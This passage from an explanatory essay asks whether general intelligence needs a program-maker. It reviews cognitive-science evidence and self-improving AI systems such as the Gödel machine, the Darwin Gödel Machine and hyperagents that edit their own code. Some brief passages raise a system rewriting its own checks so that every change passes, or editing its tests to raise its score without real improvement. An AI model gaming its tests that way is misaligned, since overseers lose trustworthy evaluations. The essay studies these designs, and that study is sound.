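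These results are good evidence that children infer more structure than which item tends to follow which. They are weaker evidence that children infer programs in particular, because the alternatives tested were so simple. For example, Pitt and colleagues did not test a neural network trained on many patterns. They also do not claim that children use their model's exact primitives or method.

### Following new instructions

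People can often do a new task correctly on the first attempt after hearing a sentence or two about it. *Rapid instructed task learning* (Cole, Laurent and Stocco, 2012) reviews research on this ability. In one design, each task combines three rules, one of each type. A participant might have to judge whether two words name sweet things, check whether the answer is the same for both, and press a button with the left index finger if it is. With four rules of each type, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks, so people can practice every rule and still meet most of the combinations for the first time.

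According to the review *Cognitive Control*, people respond correctly even the first time they try a new combination of rules. Brain scans suggest that they reuse the individual rules. Researchers trained software to recognize each rule from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the side of the front of the brain, and the software could recognize the same rules in combinations that were new to the participant.

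Cole and colleagues describe patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex who seemed to understand and remember instructions but could not act on them. So besides understanding an instruction, a healthy brain has to turn the words into a procedure.

Other primates are much slower at this. A macaque needs weeks or months to learn to respond when two pictures in a row match, which a person can do immediately. Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, correctly followed 74% of unusual spoken requests, such as "Knife the sweet potatoes", about as well as a child of two and a half.

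*Mechanisms of Rapid, Flexible Cognitive Control in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, a research project description, calls the human ability "ad hoc self-programming" because people assemble a new behavior when they need it and then discard it. When the instructions are detailed, this ability doesn't meet Thórisson and colleagues' standard for self-programming, for the same reason that compilers don't. The person composes familiar parts at run time, but the experimenter has already worked out which parts to use and in what order.

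People can also fill in steps they haven't been told. In *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization*, participants learned how a set of tasks was organized, then applied that structure to new cases without feedback. They were 96% correct, and their accuracy was close to its maximum from the first trial. They had to infer the new responses, although they already knew the general structure.

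*The task novelty paradox* argues that when a person follows a new instruction, a control network reroutes the pathways between specialized brain areas, such as those for seeing and moving. If so, the brain may not store the instruction as anything like a line of code. Rerouting would explain why people sometimes perform an instructed action in the wrong situation, like a reflex. Once the route is set up, the trigger can activate it even when the person shouldn't respond.

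### Sequences and shapes as short programs

In many of these experiments, people knew they were looking for a rule or following one. Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues argue in *Symbols and mental programs* that people also use programs when they merely watch, listen or remember. In one experiment, a dot visited the eight corners of an octagon in various orders, and people had to remember the sequence. Eight locations are more than working memory can usually hold, and people made errors more than half the time when the order was irregular. They did much better with zigzags, squares and other regular patterns.

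The researchers explain this with a small language of rotations, reflections and repetitions. A square is "turn by 90 degrees, four times", and two squares are that program repeated from a new starting corner. An irregular sequence has no short program, so a person has to remember every location. A sequence's minimum description length, the length of its shortest program in this language, predicted how many errors people made. Adults, preschoolers, and speakers of the Amazonian language Mundurucu with little or no schooling could all predict the rest of a regular sequence after three to five locations.

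Program length in a similar language predicted how well people remembered sequences made from two sounds. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* describes a language that can join parts, repeat them and put one program inside another. Almost any theory predicts that regular sequences are easier to remember, so program length has to be compared with other measures. In Dehaene and colleagues' tests, it fitted the results for sounds better than several alternatives, including how often one sound followed another and a standard method of compressing computer files.

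Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. As people followed a dot around a square, their brain activity contained signals for the numbers one to four, as if they were counting through a loop. Activity in the relevant areas rose with program length but fell for the most irregular sequences, perhaps because people could no longer find a compact program.

To study shapes, the researchers compared people with baboons. Both saw six four-sided figures and had to find the one that differed. People found this much easier when the other figures were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular, but 20 baboons showed no such difference, even after extensive training. A standard image-recognition network predicted the baboons' errors, while a model that listed properties such as right angles and parallel sides predicted those of educated adults. A mixture of the two models best predicted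 the errors of preschoolers and of unschooled Himba adults in Namibia.

The difference between people and baboons does not have to come from symbols. In 2024, Declan Campbell and colleagues reported that some large vision networks were sensitive to geometric regularity in much the way people are. These networks had no built-in geometric language, but they were trained on far more images than the network in the baboon study. A list of properties may therefore describe human perception accurately even if the brain reaches the same judgments in a different way.

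### Minds made of modules

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife. In their view, evolution equipped people with many specialized mechanisms, or modules, for problems that their ancestors regularly faced, such as recognizing faces, choosing mates and detecting cheats. A mind that started with only general methods would face too many possibilities to learn anything useful in time. The same explosion of possibilities limits program search.

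Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. Fewer than a quarter usually succeed when the rule is about letters and numbers, but about three quarters succeed when it is about who may drink beer. Cosmides attributes the difference to a module for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Dan Sperber and colleagues later made abstract versions much easier by changing how they presented the rule, so a special module may not be needed to explain the results.

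A mind made up only of modules would resemble the ten-game system with a very large stock of programs. But people did not evolve a module for continuing rows of colored shapes. Pitt and colleagues chose unfamiliar patterns for this reason, though they acknowledge that children might have used mechanisms that evolved for language. Fodor, who believed in modules for perception and language but not for thought in general, also objected that whatever decides which module should handle a problem needs to understand many kinds of problem. Rice's selector needs useful features for the same reason.

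The philosopher Peter Carruthers has tried to explain how modules could produce flexible thought without a general problem-solver. On his account, people rehearse actions and sentences in their heads, and the results become available to all the modules at once. One module's output can then activate other modules, whose outputs lead to further rehearsal. Language is especially useful because a single sentence can combine information from different modules.

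Carruthers drew on a 1999 experiment by Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues. Adults watched someone hide an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one colored wall, then turned around with their eyes closed until they lost their bearings. They normally found the right corner by combining the room's shape with the wall's color. When they had to repeat recorded speech at the same time, they often confused the corner with the one diagonally opposite, as if they were using only the shape. Later studies found that repeating speech had a weaker effect in larger rooms or when people had clearer instructions. Some fish and monkeys can also combine the two kinds of information, so combining them can't require language.

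Carruthers's theory can fit the program view. If the output of one module becomes the input of another, in an order that evolution did not fix, the mind is composing a program in the broad sense. Dehaene and colleagues also combine modules with programs. They found that the brain processes shapes, sounds and mathematics in circuits largely separate from those for spoken language, and they suggest that each domain has its own internal programming language. Expressions from one language can then serve as primitives in another.

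### Networks that learn to compose

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could not explain why people who understand some combinations of ideas also understand others. For example, anyone who can understand "Anna loves Ben" can understand "Ben loves Anna". In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni answered with a network that learned to combine invented words about as well as people do.

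In Lake and Baroni's experiment, some words stood for colored circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. People saw 14 examples and then interpreted new phrases, getting about 81% right. The researchers also trained a small transformer on 100,000 such problems, changing the meanings of the words each time so that memorizing them wouldn't help. The network had no built-in symbolic rules, but with its weights fixed after training, it got about 82% right on new problems and made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people.

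On other tests, the network failed completely when the correct answer was longer than those in training or when sentences had new structures. In 2025, Tim Woydt and colleagues argued that such networks compose only within a very restricted training setup, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge had therefore not been met. The same year, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues used Lake and Baroni's method to train a network of 5.7 million weights to combine transformations of grids. It handled new combinations better than several much larger language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini.

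People don't practice 100,000 artificial languages before such an experiment, although years of ordinary speech might provide similar training. Still, the network's success makes human performance on this task weak evidence for explicit symbols in the brain. The network had to find out what each operation did and apply it to new inputs, so it was composing programs in the broad sense, and its success doesn't show that composition is unnecessary.

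### Programs that people run and programs that describe them

A program might predict which rules people learn or which sequences they forget without anything like it running in their heads, just as equations predict where a planet will be next year without the planet solving them. Most of the evidence about list rules and children's patterns tests only such predictions, because it compares the answers of people and models rather than the steps that led to them.

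Evidence about the steps themselves is more convincing. The counting signals during the square, the delays between mental operations and the reuse of rules in new tasks all suggest that people go through some of the same stages as a program. Researchers can also specify the program in advance. In *Reasoning with programs in replay*, participants learned operations such as swapping a cartoon face's hat, then worked through new sequences of them in their heads. Since the experimenters know what the face should look like after each step, they can look for those intermediate results in participants' brain activity.

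People therefore run programs in the broad sense, and they can assemble new ones from familiar parts at the first attempt. It is less certain that they search for meta-programs, as MPL does, when they have to discover a rule for themselves. To test this, researchers could ask people for their best guess at the rule after every example. If people search as MPL does, their early guesses should include accidental features of the first examples, such as the 2 in fourth place, and they should drop those features when a new example doesn't fit. If they make random changes, as Fleet does, their wrong guesses should be much less predictable.

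## Whether the program-maker must be able to change itself

MPL writes a new program for every list rule it learns, but its designers fixed the method it uses to search for programs. A system could also improve that method. Suppose the game player from the opening example wastes most of its time testing strategies that break the rules. When it works out a strategy for the eleventh game, it makes a task program. If it also rewrites its search to discard illegal strategies before testing them, it changes its program-maker and will learn later games faster.

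It can be hard to tell whether a system has changed its program-maker or only the data its program-maker uses. DreamCoder never alters its three-phase cycle, but its growing library changes how it searches. DreamCoder has changed its program-maker only if the library counts as part of the program-maker.

### The regress of program-makers

If a general system needs a meta-program to make its task programs, a second meta-program could improve the first, but improving the second would take a third, and so on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that each added level only moves the problem up. No physical machine can have infinitely many levels, so if generality required them, nothing could be general, including people.

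Thórisson and colleagues reply that "eventually the regress will stop at a certain level", which nothing revises. Each additional level makes the system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyze. They therefore warn about self-programming without good guiding principles. For example, if the game player mistakenly rewrote its method of checking changes so that every change passed, it would no longer reject bad ones. Still, they doubt that programmers could build a system with human-level generality entirely by hand, because programmers cannot foresee how its environment will change.

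A fixed top level restricts a system less than one might expect, because the programs running on it can still change. A Python interpreter that never changes can run any Python program, including a new program-maker that writes better programs than the previous one did. However, the fixed level can make the system slow, and the system cannot remove that delay if it cannot revise the level.

### AIXI, a general agent that never changes itself

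Marcus Hutter's ideal agent AIXI has a single rule. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about how its environment works, and discards the programs that contradict what it has observed. It gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^(−l(q)), where l(q) is the program's length in bits. It then chooses the plan π that maximizes

Σ 2^(−l(q)) · R(q, π)

where R(q, π) is the total reward that the plan would earn if q described the real environment. AIXI carries out the first action of the plan, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

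Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI in effect gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The shorter program predicts 10 points behind the left door and nothing behind the right. The longer one predicts nothing behind the left door and 50 points behind the right. If we ignore later rounds, the left door is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average and the right door 0.2 × 50 = 10, so AIXI opens the right door. If it finds nothing there, it discards the longer program and chooses the left door in the next round.

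AIXI learns about its environment, but its rule for learning and planning never changes. No agent scores higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, so general intelligence in their sense does not logically require a system to change itself.

However, nobody can build AIXI. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will ever produce its next output. AIXI also has little reason to change itself. People usually rewrite a working program to save time or memory, and AIXI has unlimited amounts of both by definition. It therefore cannot show whether a machine with limited resources needs to improve its program-maker.

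Hutter also designed AIXI(t,l), a version that a computer could run in principle. According to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), AIXI(t,l) first examines every proof up to a certain length to find programs of at most l bits that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn. Before each action, it runs all these programs for up to t steps and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. If l is only 100, there could be 10^30 programs to run every time. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown from such methods at far more than a factor of 10^1000. AIXI(t,l) can never reduce this slowdown, because its method of searching for proofs is fixed.

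### OOPS

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed two systems that can improve how they make programs. The first is OOPS, the *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, which extends Levin search to a series of tasks:

1. OOPS searches for a program that solves the first task.
2. It freezes that program. Later programs can run it or edit a copy, but they cannot alter the original.
3. For the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recently frozen program and continue from there. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which can also use the frozen ones.
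4. It freezes the new solution and moves on to the next task.

OOPS runs each program while generating it, one instruction at a time, so the beginning of a program can change the probabilities of the instructions that follow. If a task calls for the same subroutine many times, for example, a program could begin by making that subroutine more likely to be chosen. OOPS can thus find better ways to search using the same procedure it uses to find solutions.

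Spending half the time on fresh programs limits how much earlier solutions can slow the search. An older method raised the probability of whatever had worked before, which could delay finding a solution if the next task was different. With OOPS, if a solution has probability P under the initial settings and takes time t to create, run and test, the search takes at most about 8t/P. Finding a one-second solution with a probability of one in a thousand would take no more than about 8,000 seconds, however misleading the earlier tasks were.

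In an experiment, OOPS first learned to write k ones followed by k twos, for k up to 30, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. It then spent a few days on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves, but OOPS found a general program that solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. Reusing its solution to the first task to change the search probabilities made this search about 1,000 times faster.

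OOPS can therefore improve its own search even though its top level is fixed. But each change to the probabilities was temporary, and Schmidhuber chose a first task that would help with the second. He also supplied primitives suited to the puzzle.

### The Gödel machine

OOPS has to test its programs, which is not always possible. A robot cannot try two ways of spending the next fifty years and then choose the better one. Schmidhuber's second design, the Gödel machine, uses proofs instead of tests, and it can rewrite any part of its software:

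1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solver, which interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it.
2. Its designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software and whatever they know about the environment. The axioms also define utility, such as the total reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life, taking the cost of computation into account.
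3. The proof searcher uses a form of Levin search to generate possible rewrites and proofs about them.
4. If it proves that a rewrite would raise expected utility, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

The proof has to establish that

expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing to search

The value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not automatically accept the first improvement it finds. The value of making a rewrite also includes its effects on all later rewrites. According to Schmidhuber, all the levels of the regress are therefore "collapsed into one". The machine doesn't need a second program-maker to improve the first, because the first can improve itself.

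Some proofs might be easy. Suppose the initial problem-solver is AIXI(t,l), which gets no reward during its enormous setup phase, and the environment gives a reward whenever the machine presses a lever. A short proof could show that the machine should stop the setup and start pressing the lever. A proof only has to show which option is better, not by how much. If the machine could double the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead, it would not need to calculate the exact benefit.

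Most useful rewrites are much harder to justify. A proof has to cover everything the rewrite might affect for the rest of the machine's life, including how the environment will respond. Nobody has axioms that describe a city street or a large language model accurately enough for this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to an AI coding agent. The tool could help the agent or confuse it, depending on the underlying model's training and the task.

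There are also limits in principle on what the machine can prove. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms an algorithm can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some rewrites could therefore be useful even though the machine could never prove that they are. Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limit.

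The machine could also spend most of its running time searching for a long proof. AI systems have become much better at proving theorems, as the matrix multiplication result illustrates. This makes the search less of an obstacle, but a faster prover would still need accurate axioms.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Instead of proving that a rewrite will help, a system can make the rewrite and test the result. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues built learning systems that changed themselves and regularly undid changes that had not led to lasting gains in reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies testing to agents that use a language model to write software. It starts with one agent, a simple Python program that gives the model a command line and a file editor. It then repeats these steps:

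1. It picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent examines records of its own performance on programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code, which creates a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

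Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One useful change let agents edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. Another had them attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt. The improvements also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system had not used during the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

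Today's models are much stronger, so the scores matter less than the comparison with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so later agents could become better programmers but never edited their successors. This version improved at first but soon leveled off. The other version had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The full system outperformed both on each benchmark. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

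The first comparison supports letting the program-maker change, but it comes from a favorable case. Editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at improving agents.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Even for programming, a high score turns out to be a poor guide to an agent's ability to produce better successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimates of agents' promise with the best scores that their descendants later achieved. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. Their own system instead judges an agent by the record of its whole family:

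family score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants / tests they took

Suppose agent A passes six tests out of ten, and its two offspring pass three out of ten each. Agent B passes four, but its offspring pass six and eight. A has the higher individual score, but its family score is 12 out of 30 (40%), compared with 18 out of 30 (60%) for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B for the next edit. Its family scores correlated with the later results at 0.78 and 0.63.

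Wang and colleagues compared their Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. In SICA, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best agent so far edits all of its own code. All three systems started from an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine produced an agent that solved 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine one that solved 32, and SICA one that solved 30. SICA hit repeated errors before using half its budget. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's two-task lead could easily be due to chance, but it also needed less than half as much processor time as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

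Wang and colleagues also prove that if a system knew how good each agent's best descendant would be, it could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. These assumptions suit software development, but they remove much of what makes a Gödel machine hard to build.

### Hyperagents

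In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for deciding what to improve, and the agents could not change them. These instructions were specific to programming. An agent that gets better at another task, such as writing poetry, doesn't necessarily get better at improving its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore put two agents into one editable program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. At first, the meta agent's main instruction is simply to modify any part of the code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions one earlier system, Gödel Agent, that also made its improvement procedure editable.

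On programming tasks, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed them for programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also had them predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The following scores are medians from five runs, on tasks that the agents had not seen:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
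|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The scores of zero for paper decisions exaggerate the differences. The initial agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. The results therefore suggest that a system that edits its own improvement procedure can do about as well as one whose procedure people have adapted to each task.

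The hyperagents also developed tools for improving themselves. They kept records of which changes had raised or lowered scores, and wrote notes for later versions. In one case, the task agent began to accept 99% of papers, which made it right only 49% of the time. After the meta agent added a check for such one-sided answers, accuracy rose to 63%.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the improved meta agents were useful for a new kind of task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They took meta agents that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to improve a task agent. Starting from the original task agent, these meta agents reached a median score of 0.620, while the original meta agent scored 0.0 under the same conditions.

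This is good evidence that the meta agents had become better at making programs in general. It also shows that a program-maker that has already improved can handle a new kind of task without changing again. In another test, hyperagents that could keep changing themselves did only slightly better, reaching 0.640 after 200 rounds. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610, so the earlier experience mostly saved time.

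### What stayed fixed

Each of these systems has parts that it cannot change:

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Which programs it considers possible | The rule for weighting programs and choosing actions |
| OOPS | Its store of programs and, temporarily, its search probabilities | The rules for freezing programs and dividing time |
| Gödel machine | All of its software, and it may build itself more hardware | The built-in rules by which its original hardware carries out each step |
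| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' code | The language model, the tests, the improvement instructions, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agents' code | The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing which agents to edit or test |
| Hyperagents | The code of both the task agent and the meta agent | The language model, the tests, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents |

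Designers have a good reason to keep the tests fixed, because a system that could edit its own tests could raise its score without improving at the task. The Gödel machine, by contrast, can change its definition of utility, but only after proving that the change is better according to the old definition.

Making more parts editable doesn't always help. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked them at random. In every run, the hyperagents reinvented a well-known method for balancing promising options against untried ones. With the rewritten rules, they scored an average of 0.491 on the paper and robot tasks, compared with 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the researchers' handmade rule. The differences were not statistically significant, and there is no evidence here that the hyperagents' more complicated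 rules were better than the handmade one.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet show that self-improvement can accelerate or continue without limit. The hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and tests stayed the same.

In the three experimental systems, the editing happens during development, when the system can test many versions of an agent. The finished agent can then work on new problems without further changes to its code. The experiments therefore show that self-editing is useful for developing an agent, but not that an agent must edit itself whenever it meets an unfamiliar task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an exception, Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

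### What people can change about themselves

People can improve how they think by learning to write down intermediate results, check their work and divide a problem into parts. But they cannot rewrite most of the machinery that makes this possible. Nobody can decide to hold fifty numbers in working memory or replace the process by which practice changes the connections between neurons. If people are generally intelligent, general intelligence does not require a system that can rewrite all of itself.

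In a footnote to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sometimes describes an AI as "more general" than people if it could rewrite its own thinking to write programs without bugs. According to Ruthenis, people already have the full algorithm for general intelligence, but it lacks "write-access to certain regions of our minds".

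Ruthenis supports this with a thought experiment about an AI that can rewrite any of its mental subroutines. A second AI watches it and deletes the subroutine for perfect Python programming whenever the first creates it. The two together can do less than the first AI could alone, but the first AI's algorithm is as general as before.

The thought experiment shows that a limit on access need not be a limit on the algorithm. It doesn't show that people have such an algorithm, because it assumes that the first AI has one. Asked whether people are a kind of Gödel machine, Schmidhuber answers, "We do not know." Ruthenis's reply also weakens the case for requiring self-change. If people count as generally intelligent despite their limited access, general intelligence doesn't require full access, though full access might make a mind much more capable.

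Access to its own parts would not be enough for a system to improve itself. A person who could adjust any connection in their own brain would not know which ones to adjust to get better at algebra. Thórisson and colleagues argue that a system can reprogram its own architecture only if it understands what the parts do, and that the parts should therefore be small and simple enough for the system to model. Python code comes much closer to meeting this requirement than neurons do, which helps explain why the experimental systems could improve their own code. The language models inside these systems have billions of weights, which are much harder to interpret, and none of the three systems could change them.

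## Whether the program-maker must be part of the agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rewrite their own code, but companies trained the language models inside them and people wrote their tests. When such a system copes with a new task, some of the credit belongs to those companies and people. In the extreme case, where a system gets every new program from outside, it is debatable whether the system is general.

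### The removal test

One can test whether the generality belongs to the system or to the supplier of its programs by removing the supplier. The system keeps every program it has already received, then faces tasks that neither it nor the supplier prepared for. If it can still do them, it has a program-maker of its own.

Deep Blue would have kept playing chess just as well without its engineers, but it would never have played checkers. Deep Blue and its engineers together could have played checkers, because the engineers could have written another program. Chollet considers a hard-coded program no more intelligent than the ink and paper someone uses to write down a proof.

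Chollet also distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, which requires that the situations also be new to the system's developer. A robot that opens the first locked door it encounters, using a routine its programmer wrote for locked doors, shows only the system-centric kind. If the programmer counts as part of the system, the robot shows neither kind, because the programmer had encountered locked doors before.

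For a neural network, the program-maker is the training process. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) points out that AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, since a released system can stay fixed while training continues elsewhere. He imagines a human expert who still solves problems brilliantly after taking a drug that blocks new long-term memories. Such an expert can work out a new procedure and use it before forgetting it. A reasoning model with fixed weights can do something similar by writing out its steps. Without its training process, a network that only plays Go cannot work out new procedures, and neither can Deep Blue.

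For a language model in a harness, the suppliers include the people who wrote the harness. If the creators of the Schema harness stopped work, GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. But a task without a grid and a list of actions might need a different harness, which Sol would have to write itself or do without.

A model that writes and stores its own tools could still succeed at some tasks without people to write tools for it. But its success rate could fall, because its tools may be worse than the ones people would have written. For such a system, the removal test measures how much it depends on those people.

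### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which generality belongs to a collection of systems instead of one agent. A service is a task, such as translating a document or steering a car, that a system performs for a person or another program. High-level services would call on narrower ones, and some services would develop new services.

Suppose someone asks such a collection of services to play the eleventh game. One service interprets the request and asks for clarification, another proposes designs, and others write a player, test it and look for its weaknesses. No single system here both writes programs and plays games. The services also don't have to modify themselves, because the player they build is a separate system.

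Drexler gives practical reasons for separating development from use. A translation system does not need the machinery of AI development, and developers can test a fixed product thoroughly before release. A central developer can also pool experience. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips would improve much more slowly than one whose software was updated using data from a whole fleet.

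A common-sense objection is that a single agent would be more efficient. It could apply what it learned in one task to the next without passing it to a separate system, a step that often loses information. Drexler replies that putting everything inside one agent doesn't remove any of the work. The agent would still need the equivalent of a full range of services, a way to coordinate them, and an automated research program to improve them. In his view, the single agent looks simpler only because the single-agent model hides this complexity. His reply is more convincing about how hard such an agent would be to build than about how efficiently it would learn once built.

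Drexler also responds to the objection that a general agent could do things no collection of services could. He says the collection would include a service that coordinates the others and presents them through a single interface, so using it could feel like using one agent. This is hard to refute because comprehensive services cover every task by definition, but the definition doesn't show that anyone can build such a collection.

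Drexler disagrees with those who expect AI that improves AI to turn into a self-modifying agent. He argues that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing chips and developing training methods, and that none of them requires universal competence. Improvement can therefore speed up across the field without any one system rewriting itself. But advanced services would make general agents easier to build, and he expects somebody to build them unless others actively prevent it.

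AI has since developed partly along these lines. Companies train models centrally and release fixed versions, and AI does a growing share of AI research. But Drexler expected that services such as translation and theorem proving would, or easily could, run on largely separate systems, and today a single language model can do both. His later post *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* extends his account to language models and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

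CAIS moves the meta-program from the agent to the collection of services, so it does not refute the claim that generality requires making programs. Drexler writes that general intelligence "requires an open-ended ability to develop novel capabilities". Without the development services, the rest would be a fixed stock, and they would fail at the eleventh game unless they could combine their abilities in a new way. CAIS counts against the stronger claim that one agent must contain the program-maker, provided that somebody can build the collection. In 2019 Drexler still expected automated AI research to depend on human insight for some time, so a collection of that period would also have failed the test if its human researchers had left.

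### Voyager's skill library

An agent can also make programs itself and store them for later. *Voyager* (2023) describes an early agent of this kind, which used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. One part of Voyager proposed tasks that would lead it to explore. GPT-4 wrote a program for each task, then revised it using feedback from the game, error messages and its own check of the result. Voyager stored its programs in a library and, as *EvoSkill* (2026) explains, retrieved them by similarity of meaning. GPT-4's weights never changed. Voyager could use its library to solve new tasks in a new Minecraft world.

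The library can also come from outside the agent. *Odyssey* (2024) gave agents a ready-made library of Minecraft skills. Models with 8 billion weights used it to perform about as well as Voyager did with GPT-4, although Voyager had needed GPT-4 to write good skills. So when a library covers a task, it may matter little who wrote it. If the library lacks a skill that the task requires, a weak model has the same problem as the ten-game system, unless it can combine the skills it has.

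### Skills written by people and by agents

In October 2025 Anthropic described a standard format for agent skills, which many agents now use. A skill is a folder that contains a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. At first the agent sees only the name and a short description of each skill. If a skill looks useful, the agent reads the instructions and opens the other files as needed. The agent can therefore have many skills available without reading them all.

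In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills from public collections and other sources. Of the roughly 767,000 they could download, 60% were a single file of instructions. Most of these skills are therefore programs only in the broad sense, with the language model as their interpreter. *EvoSkill* notes that people still wrote most skills by hand.

Li and colleagues measured how much skills help on 87 tasks from eight domains, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. A fixed script checked each answer. People supplied the skills, which explained how to handle a type of problem but did not give the answer to the task. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from records of river flow. The skill named the statistical distribution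 that the US Geological Survey uses and the functions for fitting it, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

This comparison shows how agents perform without the skills that people supplied. Their overall pass rate fell by about a third, so they could still do most of what they had achieved with the skills. The benchmark probably exaggerates how much agents depend on such skills, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose unusually good skills.

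Skills raised pass rates by 18 to 19 percentage points on tasks that came with one to three skills, but by only 10 points on tasks with four or more. The number of skills may not be the cause, because the tasks also differed. However, unhelpful library entries slow program search in a similar way.

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills. One session read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve the task itself. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. The pass rates, in percent, were as follows:

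| Harness and model | No skills | Agent's own skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the survey *SoK* (2026) cites an earlier SkillsBench result in which self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points.

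Bad advice was only part of the problem. Li and colleagues closely examined a small set of runs, mostly ones with extreme results. In 10 of 12, the fresh session never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content could not have affected the outcome. In another case, the skill-writing session had produced and checked a correct 3D file. Because it was not supposed to solve the task, it left the file in a temporary folder, and the run ended before the session finished writing the skill. The efficiency objection to CAIS predicts this kind of waste, although a better handoff might prevent it.

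Other skills did contain bad advice. One, for measuring vital signs by radar, left out a cross-check that the human-written version included, and its limits were too loose to catch an implausible result. The clearest success was also misleading, because the session that wrote the skill could inspect the app the skill was meant to fix. The skill listed the exact parts of that app that needed changing, so it would not have helped with a different one.

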